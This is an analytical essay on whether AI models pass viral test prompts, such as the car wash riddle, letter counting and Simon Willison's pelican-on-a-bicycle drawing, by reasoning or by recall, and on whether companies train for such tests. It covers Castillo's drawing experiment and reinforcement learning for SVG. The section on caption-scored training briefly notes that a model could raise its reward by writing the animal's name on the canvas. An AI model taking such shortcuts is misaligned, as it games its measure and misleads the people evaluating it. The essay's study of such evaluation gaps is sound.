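GPT-5.2's results on the car wash question have varied widely, which could happen without any retraining. It scored 0 out of 10 in February. In *The Carwash Test, Part II* (2026), Christopher Horrocks reports that it failed in ChatGPT with thinking switched off and passed with thinking on. It also passed in Microsoft's Copilot with thinking off, after he told it not to search and to use only its own reasoning. That instruction may have helped by hinting that the question needed some thought. In a later poll by Opper, GPT-5.2 chose driving.

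Horrocks also noticed that, with thinking off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 gave the same wrong answer in ChatGPT, word for word. The app may have sent the question to one shared model or reused a stored reply. Either way, the four results amount to one, which is a reason to be careful when counting how many models pass.

Silent updates are a third possibility, because companies don't always announce changes to the models behind their apps. In April, DeepSeek R1 worked out the right answer in its visible reasoning, then decided that the question was a riddle and switched to "walk". In May, after an update, it still took the question for a riddle but answered "drive". Horrocks doesn't say whether DeepSeek fixed this on purpose. He ran each configuration only once on each occasion, so the change could be chance. A model that is right half the time will fail and then pass in a quarter of such comparisons.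 Still, the April reply shows that recognising a riddle doesn't always help, because many riddles have a surprising answer and the surprising answer is wrong here.

### When the answer comes from a search

Commentary can also reach a model without being in its training data. In a Hacker News thread started by felix089, the user PaulHoule reported asking Google Search whether it knew about a car wash question that most AI agents get wrong, and whether it could do better. The reply he posted said that the test "has gone viral recently", quoted the question, explained why other models fail and answered "drive".

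PaulHoule had mentioned the test, so this was hardly a fair attempt at the riddle. But only days after the riddle became famous, the system could repeat the question, the usual mistake and why it is wrong, almost certainly because it had found them on the web.

A model's response can draw on online discussion of a test even when the prompt doesn't mention the test. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a poll of six models that all answered correctly, the response from Perplexity's Sonar Pro mentioned "the AI car wash test" and described its answer as "confirmed by top models like Opus 4.6 and GPT-5". In another poll, its response again cited pages that describe the test and list the models that pass. This is the clearest evidence we have that commentary contributed to a pass, because the response identified its source. If the commentary were in the training data, we would normally see only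 the answer.

In a third poll, Sonar Pro voted to walk even though its sources described the test and gave the answer. It changed its vote only after receiving the other models' arguments. Its explanation was that it had at first put trivial matters of time and environment ahead of the task.

Testers can rule out search by using a model's programming interface with search disabled. In an app, they have to rely on telling the model not to search, as Horrocks did with Copilot. According to his methods page, *The Carwash Test*, he also deletes each chat afterwards in case the system learns from it or looks it up later.

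### Results from newer models

In the available results, not all models trained after February pass, which suggests that commentary didn't simply teach them the answer. In two of Opper's polls, one with a forced vote and the other with free answers, Claude Opus 4.8 said to drive and GPT-5.5 said to walk. Horrocks found that GPT-5.5 passed with thinking on, so it probably had the ability and didn't use it. Another model in the first poll gave the right answer for a bad reason, saying that driving "eliminates the need to walk with a potentially wet car".

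Anthropic's models did particularly well in Horrocks's tests in May, when all three that could adjust their own amount of thinking passed. He pointed out that people had tested Claude on this question more than any other system, and that he couldn't tell from outside whether exposure had helped. The best evidence against that explanation is that Claude Opus 4.6 passed ten times out of ten when the riddle was four days old and, in July, correctly answered all the car-wash-like questions in CORE-100, which suggests it had the skill from the start.

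The controlled studies cover only models available in July, so they don't include OpenAI's GPT-6 models or Anthropic's Fable series. The online discussion has had much more time to enter those models' training data. They are also much stronger, so a pass on the original question would hardly show whether skill or the discussion was responsible.

### Counting the r's in "strawberry"

An older example is "How many r's are in 'strawberry'?", which people enjoyed asking chatbots in 2024 because many wrongly answered two.

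Counting letters is hard for a language model because it receives a number for each token instead of the letters themselves. GPT-4's software splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" when the word stands alone, but treats it as a single token when it follows a space. The numbers don't show that "berry" contains two r's, so the model has to recall each token's spelling from training and then count the letters. It does much better if it first writes the word out one letter at a time, because each letter then becomes its own token.

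The answer spread as widely as the question. OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, included a coded message for the model to decode. The solution was "There are three r's in strawberry". So the company knew the joke, and its web page now contained the answer, which future models could learn.

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, and the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, included an instruction to number each word, letter or character before giving a total. This instruction didn't change the model's weights, but it would help with counting in any word. Users also reported finding a hidden instruction for "strawberry" alone, which had Claude build a clickable program to count the r's. That was a clear case of special handling for one viral prompt, though it was obviously meant as a joke. The published prompt for Claude 4,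 three months later, no longer included the counting instruction, perhaps because the new model didn't need it.

Testing for recall is easy with letter counting, because there are many other words to try. In August 2025, just after GPT-5 came out, the sociologist Kieran Healy showed that it kept answering that "blueberry" has three b's. The "three" may have come from the famous answer about "strawberry", or the model may have miscounted. One word can't settle which, because a model that guesses between one, two and three will be right a third of the time. A fair test needs dozens of words, including made-up ones whose spelling nobody has discussed.

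### When the remembered answer is wrong

The most convincing sign of recall is a model giving a riddle's usual answer to an altered version where that answer is wrong. In a well-known riddle, a man dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the surgeon refuses to operate because "he's my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother. An altered version introduces the surgeon as the boy's father and then asks who the surgeon is. Although this version states the answer, many chatbots of 2024 and 2025 replied that the surgeon was the boy's mother, and some added a remark about gender stereotypes.

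That reply is hard to explain without the original riddle. Poor reasoning could produce many different wrong answers, but it wouldn't explain why a model contradicts the text with exactly the answer to a different question. If a model relying on memory makes this mistake 60% of the time, and a model reading the text afresh makes it 2% of the time, then seeing the mistake multiplies the odds of recall by 30. A correct answer to the original riddle is much weaker evidence. If the first model gives it 95% of the time and the second 80%, it multiplies the odds by only about 1.2.

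Anthropic knew about this weakness too. In the same prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it told the model to quote every premise of a classic puzzle word for word "to confirm it's not dealing with a new variant".

A correct answer to an altered riddle is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't memorised the original, because it may have memorised the original and still accounted for the change. Altered riddles also become famous. People have now discussed the version in which the surgeon is the father so often that a model could have memorised it too, so testers have to keep inventing new ones. Willison similarly asks for drawings of other animals on other vehicles, but a drawing prompt has no memorised answer that would be plainly wrong once the prompt changes.

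For the car wash riddle, I would tell the model that the car is already at the car wash, 50 metres away, and that its owner wants to go and wash it. The correct answer is to walk. A model that answers "drive, because the car has to be there" seems to be reciting, but the CORE-100 results show that models also apply requirements wrongly in questions that were never famous. The test therefore needs a comparison, such as a question about a car that is already at a tyre shop. If a model wrongly says "drive" in 40% of attempts for the car wash and 15% for the tyre shop, the 25-point difference is a reasonable estimate of how often it answers wrongly because the original riddle is famous.

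## Would training for one prompt be caught? Comparisons with similar prompts

A model that has memorised a riddle may repeat the usual answer even when the question has changed. A drawing prompt has no usual answer, so testers compare the quality of drawings across similar prompts instead. If a model draws a pelican on a bicycle much better than an otter on a scooter, something other than general drawing skill has probably helped with the pelican. In November 2025 Willison said he didn't think companies were training for his prompt, mainly because this comparison would expose them.

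### Would a company risk it?

If a model ever drew an excellent pelican, Willison wrote, he would ask it for many other creatures on many other kinds of transport. If those drawings were notably worse, it would be obvious what had happened. He didn't add that getting caught would hurt the company, but the argument needs that too. In full, it has three premises:

1. Training for the famous prompt would make a model noticeably better at it than at similar prompts.
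2. People would try similar prompts and notice.
3. Getting caught would cost the company more than a good pelican is worth.

If all three are true, a sensible company won't train for the prompt. If one did anyway, testers could still find the gap, so the comparison is useful even if it doesn't deter anyone.

The gap between a model's results on the famous prompt and on similar prompts depends on how narrowly the company trains it. Training only on pelicans riding bicycles should produce a large gap, but a careful company would include other animals and vehicles, which would shrink or eliminate it. Even narrow training may improve other drawings, because a model that has learned where the pedals and saddle go for a pelican can put them in the same places for a heron.

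People weren't checking very thoroughly either. When Castillo published his experiment in July 2026, Willison said that his own checks had been random and far less diligent than Castillo's. He had also promised to check only if a model drew an excellent pelican, so a company that trained its model to draw a mediocre pelican instead of a terrible one might have gone unnoticed.

*Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican...* (Willison, 2026) describes one of those checks, from April 2026. Qwen, a 21-gigabyte model from Alibaba, had drawn a better pelican on a bicycle than Anthropic's latest model, Opus, which got the bicycle frame wrong in both attempts. The result gave Willison "a little glint of suspicion", so he tried one of the prompts he had been keeping secret, a flamingo riding a unicycle. Qwen won again with a flamingo that had sunglasses, a bow tie and apparently a cigarette,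 while Opus drew a competent but dull one.

Willison took this as a sign that Alibaba wasn't cheating, but the evidence is fairly weak. He compared only one flamingo from each model, and he preferred Qwen's partly for a joking comment in its code, "Sunglasses on flamingo!" A flamingo on a unicycle is also similar to a pelican on a bicycle, since both are waterbirds on vehicles with pedals, so training on pelicans could have helped. And once he published the check, the prompt was no longer secret.

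A check that month on GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, used a less similar subject. After the model drew a good pelican, someone on Bluesky suggested a North Virginia opossum on an e-scooter. Willison got an animated opossum with a bobbing tail and the caption "Cruising the commonwealth since dusk". Its only fault was that the eyes sometimes fell off when it blinked. Willison wrote in May that other models he tried "don't even come close". Z.ai very probably hadn't trained for this prompt, so the model's skill wasn't confined to pelicans.

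It is hard to say how much being caught would hurt a company. Willison would be pleased, since he joked in the November post that his long-term plan was to trick several companies into spending vast resources on cheating until he got a great pelican. The more serious risk is that customers would wonder which other tests the company had trained for. But the company could blame online discussion of the prompt, which could also make a model do better on it than on similar prompts. The benefit of a good pelican is also small, perhaps a popular comment on launch day. So we can't be confident that fear of exposure stops companies from training for the prompt. Comparing results on it with results on similar prompts would at least show whether there is a gap.

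### Denials and bad drawings

Willison also cited Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, who denied that the company tunes its models for SVG art. His denial is better evidence than a vague assurance because it is specific and many of his colleagues would have known if it was false. But an employee may not know everything in the data that a company buys, and McLaughlin spoke only for OpenAI.

Willison also argued that the drawings were too bad for companies to have been training for his test. If they were, he wrote, the training "clearly is not going well". This assumes that training would have improved the drawings, which is plausible. In August 2026 Willison linked to a project by Surya Narreddi, who had used reinforcement learning to get a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters to paint beautiful watercolours by writing code. If that works with a fairly small model, a large AI company could probably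 have got a decent drawing of a pelican if it had tried. A half-hearted attempt might still have failed, especially with the weaker models of 2025.

By autumn 2026 this argument no longer held for the leading companies, because even their mid-priced models drew well. GPT-6.1 Terra drew a correct frame with a foot on each side of it for 11 cents, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did the same for under 6 cents. The argument still partly holds for models that draw less well, such as GLM-5.4.

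### Castillo's 1,008 drawings

In July 2026 Castillo made the comparison systematically by combining eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). This gave him 48 prompts, all worded almost exactly like Willison's. He included the flamingo and heron because they resemble pelicans. He expected the cat, raccoon and otter to be easy, the antelope to be hard, and the whale to be as different from a pelican as possible.

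He gave every prompt three times to each of seven models: Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.7-Max. With 48 prompts, that made 1,008 drawings. He asked for the same reasoning effort each time and retried when a model returned no usable picture, which took 11 retries in total. The experiment cost about $80.

A judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated each drawing separately from 1 to 5 on the animal, the vehicle, and how well the action made sense. The drawing's score was the average of these three ratings. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, recorded which way the subject faced and what else was in the scene.

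Castillo first looked through the pictures himself and found that no model's pelicans on bicycles stood out from its other drawings. One pelican by GLM-5.2 seemed slightly better than the rest, but the same batch included a "pretty cool heron on a skateboard".

The judge's ratings didn't favour the famous pelican on a bicycle either. It came 42nd of the 48 combinations. Pelicans came sixth of the eight animals, behind cats, whales, raccoons, herons and antelopes. Bicycles came fifth of the six vehicles, almost level with planes. Planes did badly partly because some models took "plane" to mean a flat surface and stood the animal on it.

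These rankings do not rule out targeted training, because pelicans and bicycles are hard to draw. A model trained heavily on the famous scene could still draw it worse than a cat on a skateboard. Castillo therefore used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor contributes to a score. It estimated whether each model did unusually well on pelicans, on bicycles, or on the two together, after adjusting for the difficulty of each of the 48 combinations and how well the model drew overall.

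No model did unusually well on pelicans. The estimates ranged from −0.11 to +0.14 points, and none was close to statistical significance. For bicycles, they ranged from −0.18 for Grok 4.5 to +0.27 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The Gemini result had a p-value of 0.022, which means a difference at least that large would appear about 2% of the time if the model had no real advantage.

GLM-5.2 had the largest boost for the exact combination of pelican and bicycle, at +0.35 points (p = 0.12). Even if none of the seven models had a real boost, there would be about a 59% chance that at least one of them would get a result this extreme in either direction (1 − 0.88⁷ ≈ 0.59). This result therefore gives little reason to accuse Z.ai of training for the prompt.

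Castillo dismisses the Gemini result for the same reason. He ran 21 tests, three for each model, and at the usual threshold of 0.05 we should expect about one false positive. His reasoning is fair, but Google is the only company Willison knows to have invested in SVG drawing, so a real advantage on bicycles would not be surprising. A new set of Gemini drawings would help settle whether the advantage is real.

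### What counts as an extra boost

For a balanced grid like Castillo's, we can work out the extra boost from averages. Take a model's average score for four groups of drawings:

- F: the famous prompt, a pelican on a bicycle
- P: pelicans on the other five vehicles
- V: the other seven animals on bicycles
- R: the other seven animals on the other five vehicles

Then calculate

G = (F − V) − (P − R)

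F − V is the pelican's advantage over other animals when they are all on bicycles, and P − R is its advantage on other vehicles. If a model is just good at pelicans, both go up and G stays the same. Some pairings are naturally harder or easier than their parts suggest, so the extra boost is the model's G minus the average G of all the models.

Here is an example with invented scores.

| | F | P | V | R | G |
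|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected model | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Average of all models | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

The suspected model scores 0.7 points above average on the famous prompt, but only 0.4 of those points (0.6 − 0.2) are its extra boost. The other 0.3 comes from its being relatively good at pelicans and at bicycles, minus a little because it is slightly worse than average at everything else.

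We have to look at all three estimates together, because targeted training could also improve a model's other pelicans and other bicycles. If it improved all of those as much as the drawing for the famous prompt, G would fall, and the advantage would show up in the separate estimates for pelicans and bicycles.

### How small a boost could the experiment find?

Castillo's average margin of error, about 0.6 points either way, seems to apply to the exact combination, for which he had only three drawings per model. His p-values imply margins of about 0.2 for pelicans or bicycles alone, for which he had many more drawings to average.

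With a margin of 0.6, the experiment could easily miss quite a large boost. If a company's training had added 0.6 points to a model's score on the famous prompt, on a 1-to-5 scale, the result would have been significant only about half the time. The boost would have had to be nearly 0.9 points to give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting it. The margin for GLM-5.2 was somewhat narrower, and its true boost could plausibly be anything from about −0.1 to +0.8.

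More drawings would reduce the margin of error, which shrinks with the square root of their number. To cut it from 0.6 to 0.2, Castillo would have needed nine times as many drawings, or 27 of each prompt from each model. The total would have been 9,072 drawings, at a cost of about $720.

There is a cheaper way, because most of the uncertainty comes from the three drawings of the famous prompt. If all drawings vary by about the same amount, the uncertainty (as a variance) is proportional to one divided by the number of drawings in each of the four groups, added together:

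1/3 + 1/15 + 1/21 + 1/105 ≈ 0.457

To get the margin down to 0.2, this sum has to fall to a ninth of its size, or about 0.051. Suppose each model draws the famous prompt 70 times, draws each of the 12 prompts that have either a pelican or a bicycle 13 times, and draws the other 35 three times each, as before. The sum is then

1/70 + 1/65 + 1/91 + 1/105 ≈ 0.050

That takes 331 drawings per model, or 2,317 for all seven, and would cost about $180. Adding only more drawings of pelicans on bicycles, without more of the related prompts to compare them with, could not bring the margin below about 0.3.

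Extra drawings would also average out the judge's random errors, but not its biases. Castillo did not check whether Luna gives the same picture the same rating twice, or how closely its ratings match people's. Luna comes from the same family as GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the models tested. If Luna's ratings favor Terra's style, they would raise Terra's scores for all 48 prompts, and comparing its scores across prompts would cancel that out.

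A bigger limitation is that he tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's mid-priced models instead of their best, and did so before the autumn releases that finally drew excellent pelicans. Willison's argument from bad drawings no longer works for those newer models, so this test matters most for them. The 48 prompts and the results are now public, so a new version should use different animals and vehicles.

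Still, the experiment is strong evidence against the sort of cheating Willison imagined, where a model draws a great pelican on a bicycle but is terrible at everything similar. At least in July, none of these seven models was like that.

### A boost that every model shares

Because the regression compares each model with the average, it can't detect a boost that all of them share. In the invented example, suppose public discussion of the pelican had added 0.5 points to every model's score on the famous prompt. Without that discussion, the suspected model's F would have been 3.7 and the average 3.0. Both values of G would have been 0.5 lower, at 0.1 and −0.3, but they would still have differed by 0.4. The shared half point would affect the regression in the same way as a pelican on a bicycle being easier to draw.

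This is a serious gap for anyone interested in whether online discussion of a prompt helps models pass it. All seven companies probably train on much of the same web text, so the discussion could easily have helped all their models by similar amounts.

Targeted training would also be hard to see if most companies did it. Suppose it adds 0.7 points. If one company out of seven does it, the average rises by 0.1, so its model shows a boost of 0.6 and the others each show −0.1. If six companies do it, the average rises by 0.6, so their models each show a boost of only 0.1. The one honest company's model shows −0.6 and seems oddly weak at this one scene.

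The raw rankings give some evidence against a large shared boost, which should have lifted pelicans above similar birds. Pelicans came between herons and flamingos. The judge also found a missing or disconnected part on two-thirds of the bicycles, so if these models learned to draw bicycles from nearly two years of online complaints about the frames, they didn't learn to do it very well.

That is evidence against a large shared boost, but not against a small one. Without the discussion, pelicans might have come last and the bicycles might have been even worse. To separate the effect of a shared boost from that of difficulty, we would need evidence that the discussion can't have affected, such as drawings by models trained before Willison published the prompt.

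Castillo acknowledges that his test can't detect training on many kinds of animals and vehicles either, and he finds that more plausible than training on pelicans alone.

### Why do all the pelicans face right?

Some people suspect that models have memorised the whole scene. One Hacker News user, in a discussion under a comment by OtherShrezzing, remarked that the art style was more or less uniform and that AI pelicans never seem to be drawn in the style of a European comic book. Castillo's results appeared to add to the suspicion, because all 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, while no other combination always faced the same way.

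But these models usually draw their subjects facing right. They did so in 60% of all the drawings, 78% of those with pelicans and 81% of those with bicycles. A bicycle's chain is on its right side, so photographs that show the chain have the bicycle facing right, and the models have presumably learned from many such photographs.

We can combine these tendencies to estimate how likely all 21 pelicans were to face right. The odds of facing right are about 1.5 to 1 overall, 3.5 to 1 for pelicans and 4.3 to 1 for bicycles. If the two tendencies are independent, the odds for a pelican on a bicycle are 3.5 × 4.3 / 1.5, or about 10 to 1, which is a probability of 91%. The chance that all 21 face right is then 0.91²¹, or about 14%. Drawings by the same model tend to be alike, which makes this result even more likely.

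Other combinations came close. Pelicans on scooters faced right in 20 of 21 drawings, and herons on bicycles in 19. Antelopes on scooters also faced right in 20, though nobody suspects the companies of training for that prompt.

Castillo also checked for recurring details, such as a sun or a scarf, and found the famous pelican scene no more repetitive than others. Every flamingo on a boat came with a sun, 38% of otters on planes wore scarves, and 38% of cats on bicycles had a basket. Models evidently add stock details even to scenes that hardly anyone has discussed. A recurring scarf on the pelican is therefore poor evidence of memorisation unless scarves are much rarer on other animals.

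### The sloth on a skateboard

Critics have found individual cases that look much worse. Willison had said on Hacker News that he looked forward to catching a model that was great at the pelican but terrible at, for example, a sloth on a skateboard. A user called Topfi then tried the sloth prompt on the Qwen model that had beaten Opus 4.7 in April. The result was "barely recognisable as anything", while Opus drew a far better sloth. Topfi said finding this took less than five minutes.

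Topfi's other example was xAI's Grok 4 Fast. It drew a fairly consistent pelican, but its mushroom in a rowboat was also barely recognisable. Topfi concluded that the pelican test was "clearly polluted" and was suspicious of the companies, but could not say whether they had trained for the prompt on purpose or had just failed to clean their data.

The sloth is a better test than it may look, because Willison had named the prompt before Topfi tried it. But Topfi chose the model afterwards, because it had drawn a surprisingly good pelican. A surprisingly good drawing is often partly luck, so the next one will tend to be worse.

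Suppose that Opus is really 0.3 points better than Qwen at both prompts, and that chance shifts each drawing by about half a point, which is roughly what Castillo's margins imply. With one drawing each, Qwen will win 34% of the time. If someone picks out Qwen's surprise win with the pelican and then tries the sloth, Opus will reverse the result 66% of the time, even without any contamination.

Luck of that size would explain an ordinary defeat, but probably not a sloth that nobody could recognise. The Qwen model may have been bad at drawing sloths. *2 posts tagged “tom-gally”* (Willison, 2025) describes four models' attempts at a sloth steering an excavator. Two of the sloths were blobs, one was not quite recognisable, and one looked like a green alien. The models came from Anthropic, Google and xAI, so sloths seem to have been hard for models in general at that time. Opus 4.7 came out five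 months later and may have learned to draw them before a small Qwen model did.

The flamingo on a unicycle also counts against the idea that Qwen could draw only the famous scene. Qwen drew the pelican and flamingo well but the sloth badly, which could mean that it was trained to draw birds or vehicles with pedals, or that its skills are uneven. Three drawings are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

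Castillo's experiment doesn't settle whether Topfi's claim is right, because he tested newer and larger models from both companies, Qwen3.7-Max and Grok 4.5. Small models may be more likely to show a gap, since they have less general skill to rely on when the subject is unfamiliar. To test the claim, someone could have the small Qwen model and several others draw both scenes 20 times each, along with a few more animals and vehicles. If the quality of Qwen's drawings dropped much more from pelicans to sloths than the other models' did, and also dropped on most of the other subjects, the charge of contamination would be convincing.

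### Octopuses, starfish and other alternatives

If only the animal and the vehicle change, every prompt is still for a picture of an animal riding something, which is a drawback. The translator Tom Gally asked Claude to help write a more varied set of 30 prompts, in which a creature or plant does something unlikely, such as an octopus operating a pipe organ, a giraffe assembling a grandfather clock or an orchid supporting a pergola. By November 2025 he had run them on nine leading models.

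The models' drawings differed greatly. When asked for a butterfly inspecting a steam engine, Gemini 3.0 Pro drew the best engine, with the butterfly hovering near its chimney, while DeepSeek V3.2-Exp drew a floating brown pill and a butterfly that was possibly on fire. Willison thought the collection gave a very good idea of which models were best at SVG art.

Gally's gallery, *Pelican-bicycle alternatives* (2026), now includes ten models from 2025 and six from 2026, which have so far done the first ten prompts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba have models in both groups, so we can see whether their newer models have improved on scenes that few people have discussed. The pelican's progress looks suspicious if drawings of the octopus and the giraffe have hardly changed, but it needs no special explanation if they have improved as much.

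The 2026 group doesn't include Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 came closest to a boost in Castillo's experiment. The gallery shows only one picture per model for each prompt and gives no scores, so viewers have to judge for themselves, and lucky drawings will mislead them. None of the 30 prompts mentions a pelican or a bicycle, so a fair comparison needs new pelican drawings made in the same way.

A gap in quality between two pictures can look like a sign of contamination when the model spent longer on one of them. Claude Fable 5.1 took 66 seconds and 30 cents to draw Gally's starfish driving a bulldozer, but almost 14 minutes and $3.30 to draw the pelican that impressed Willison in September. Some of that difference may come from the subjects, but the pelican was made at the highest effort setting and the starfish very probably wasn't.

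Gally's site also carries instructions for OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's crawlers to stay away, and a label that forbids training on its contents. This should slow the spread of the drawings if the companies comply. But it can't make the prompts secret again, because Willison's public post from 2025 quotes several of them and describes what was wrong with the pictures.

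## Training on a whole kind of task

If a company trained its model to draw every sort of animal on every sort of vehicle, comparisons with similar prompts wouldn't reveal it, because the model's drawings of an otter on a scooter would improve along with its drawings of a pelican on a bicycle. Castillo found this more plausible than training for the pelican alone, and Willison thinks Google may have done it. Researchers have published several ways to train a model to draw, and none of them requires a picture of a pelican on a bicycle.

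### Teaching a model to draw with code

The simplest way is to collect drawings and have the model imitate them. In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 1.7 million images paired with their SVG files to train two of Alibaba's Qwen models to write the file when shown the image. But this kind of training only compares the model's code with the original file and never draws the result, so one wrong number counts as a tiny error even if it puts a wheel on the other side of the canvas. On complicated images, models trained this way often repeated themselves or wrote code that no longer matched the image.

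The researchers therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning. They picked 20,000 detailed images, and at each step the model made 64 attempts at each of 32 images. A program turned the code from each attempt into a picture, then scored the attempt on how closely the picture matched the original and how short the code was. After 500 steps, the model had made about a million drawings. This took three days on 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, that is about $7,000, which any AI company could afford.

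The pelican test starts from words instead of an image. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters for that version of the task. They used 95,026 captions, half from photographs and half from illustrations. For each caption, the training went like this:

1. The model writes a group of SVG files.
2. A program tries to render each one. A file that fails scores 0.
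3. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, measures the cosine similarity c between the picture and the caption. The score is R = (c + 1)/2, which runs from 0 to 1.
4. Training makes the files that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

The size of each push depends on how far a file's score is from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

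Suppose four files score 0.50, 0.54, 0.58 and 0, the last because it didn't render. The mean is 0.405 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the values of A are about 0.40, 0.57, 0.74 and −1.72. While some files still fail to render, the model mostly learns not to write broken ones. If the group contained only the three working files, the values would be −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so a small difference in similarity would have a large effect.

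This method needs no correct drawing to copy, so a developer could train a model on "a heron on a scooter" even if nobody had ever drawn one. Developers do have to guard against shortcuts. Chen and colleagues removed captions and drawings that involved text, because a model could otherwise raise its score by writing a word such as "pelican" on the canvas.

They then had a judge model check whether drawings matched prompts about colours, positions and numbers of objects. The table shows some of the scores, out of 100.

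| Model | Colours | Objects in front of or behind others | Counting | Average of all categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 90.5 | 74.4 | 89.4 | 84.8 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 88.9 | 62.0 | 78.8 | 77.5 |
| Qwen 7B after training | 84.3 | 53.9 | 56.8 | 60.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6 | 43.8 | 57.4 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 62.2 | 37.3 | 52.7 | 48.3 |
| Qwen 7B before training | 7.1 | 5.8 | 16.1 | 8.8 |

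The gain is very large, but the test closely resembled the training. Its prompts used 80 common objects from the same photo collection that supplied half the training captions. The trained model was also much better at colours than at depth, which a model has to get right to draw a leg on each side of a bicycle frame. SigLIP only measures how well the whole picture fits the caption, so a misplaced leg may barely change the score. A developer who wanted good pelican drawings would probably need a scoring method that penalises such mistakes.

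Training on a whole kind of task may create a skill or only bring out one the model already had. In Wang and Heckel's maths experiment, a little practice brought the original model nearly level with models that had trained for longer. Drawing seems to be different. Chen and colleagues had a version of their model from step 30 of training make many attempts at each prompt, and kept the best. They estimated that it would need between 1 million and 100 million attempts to match later versions. But they got those figures by extending a trend line far beyond their data, and they measured quality with SigLIP, whose scores the later versions had been trained to raise. Still, the model's code changed in a way that looks like learning to draw. At step 30 it built a motorcycle from four badly placed parts, and at step 900 from eight well-placed ones.

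The trained model also began to add details the prompt hadn't asked for, such as sprinkles on a cake or a surfer on a beach. This could also explain why models repeatedly put fish in the bicycle's basket when they draw a pelican riding a bicycle. A model rewarded for pictures that fit their captions may learn that adding suitable details increases its reward, even if it has never seen another drawing of a pelican on a bicycle.

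Newer methods give the model more detailed feedback. *RefineSVG* (2026) adds a reward for efficient code, because models trained with reinforcement learning tend to add shapes that don't improve the picture. *IR4RL* (2026) scores the unfinished drawing at several stages as well as the final picture, which consistently worked better than scoring only the final picture. A single final score makes it hard to tell which part of the drawing raised it, such as the beak or the bicycle. Both methods train models to copy a given image, but a developer could combine similar ideas with training from captions.

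### What Google has shown

Google has advertised its models' SVG drawing more openly than its competitors have. On 12 February 2026, its Gemini 3 Deep Think drew the best pelican that Willison had seen up to then. Willison (2026, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*) then gave it a harder prompt, asking for a California brown pelican in full breeding plumage, clearly pedalling a bicycle with spokes and a correct frame. The model drew the bicycle well but the bird less convincingly, and when it described the picture, it called the bird a mix between a pelican and a frigatebird.

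A week later, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* announcement listed "code-based animation" first among the model's practical uses. The model could turn a text prompt into an animated SVG that was ready for a website, stayed sharp at any size and took up far less space than a video. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* product page also shows the model animating a still SVG. Neither page mentions pelicans or how Google trained the model to draw.

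Jeff Dean's video with the pelican, the frog and the giraffe was for the same release. Willison (2026) writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* that the video also showed an ostrich on roller skates, a turtle doing a skateboard trick and a dachshund driving a stretch limousine. The video looks very much like a reply to Willison's promise, three months earlier, to try other creatures on other vehicles.

Google's demonstration is good evidence that Gemini could draw more than the famous scene. It is weaker evidence of how reliably Gemini could do so, since Google chose what to show and may have picked the best of many attempts. The scenes fit Willison's suspicion about training on animals and vehicles, but a company that had done no such training and only wanted to answer his challenge would have chosen the same kind of scenes.

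The game that Google showed with Gemini 4 Carbon in November is even weaker evidence of SVG training. According to the description Willison quotes, the model directed a team of AI agents that built the objects in Blender, a 3D modelling program, and assembled the game with a web graphics library. Training on thousands of flat SVG pelicans would have helped little with that. Somebody at Google evidently wanted a pelican on a bicycle in the demonstration, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, shared it.

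People at Google care about SVG and enjoy the joke, but that doesn't show that the company trained Gemini on Willison's prompt. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the cheaper model that Google gives to free users, drew much plainer pelicans than Carbon did at the low, medium and high settings. This is a small reason to doubt that Google trained on the prompt, since it would have had good reason to include its free model. Training on SVG drawing in general is more likely. However, Willison didn't explain how Google's staff had "invested" in SVG, and the word could mean anything from buying drawings to running the kind of reinforcement learning described above.

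### Giving every model the same practice

If one company trains its models to draw and another doesn't, comparing their pelican drawings partly measures how much the models have practised drawing. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues raised the same problem with written tests in July 2024. They tested 56 models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

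They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after it, because developers' reports from around then began to mention question-and-answer material in pretraining. Then they fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used to pretrain it, and r is the accuracy it would get by guessing. Accuracy stays at r until log C passes the threshold c, then rises at the rate α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are than older models pretrained with the same computing power. The difference was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

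The researchers then gave every model the same extra training. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests to prepare the models for MMLU, and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both benchmarks, too little to distinguish from chance. The older models gained far more from the practice, presumably because the newer ones had already had similar training.

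Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tried to create a similar gap, because equal scores after heavy training don't prove that practice caused the original one. They gave the extra training to copies of the older models and compared them with the originals. The copies led by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, which was close to the newer models' lead. Training both groups removed the lead again.

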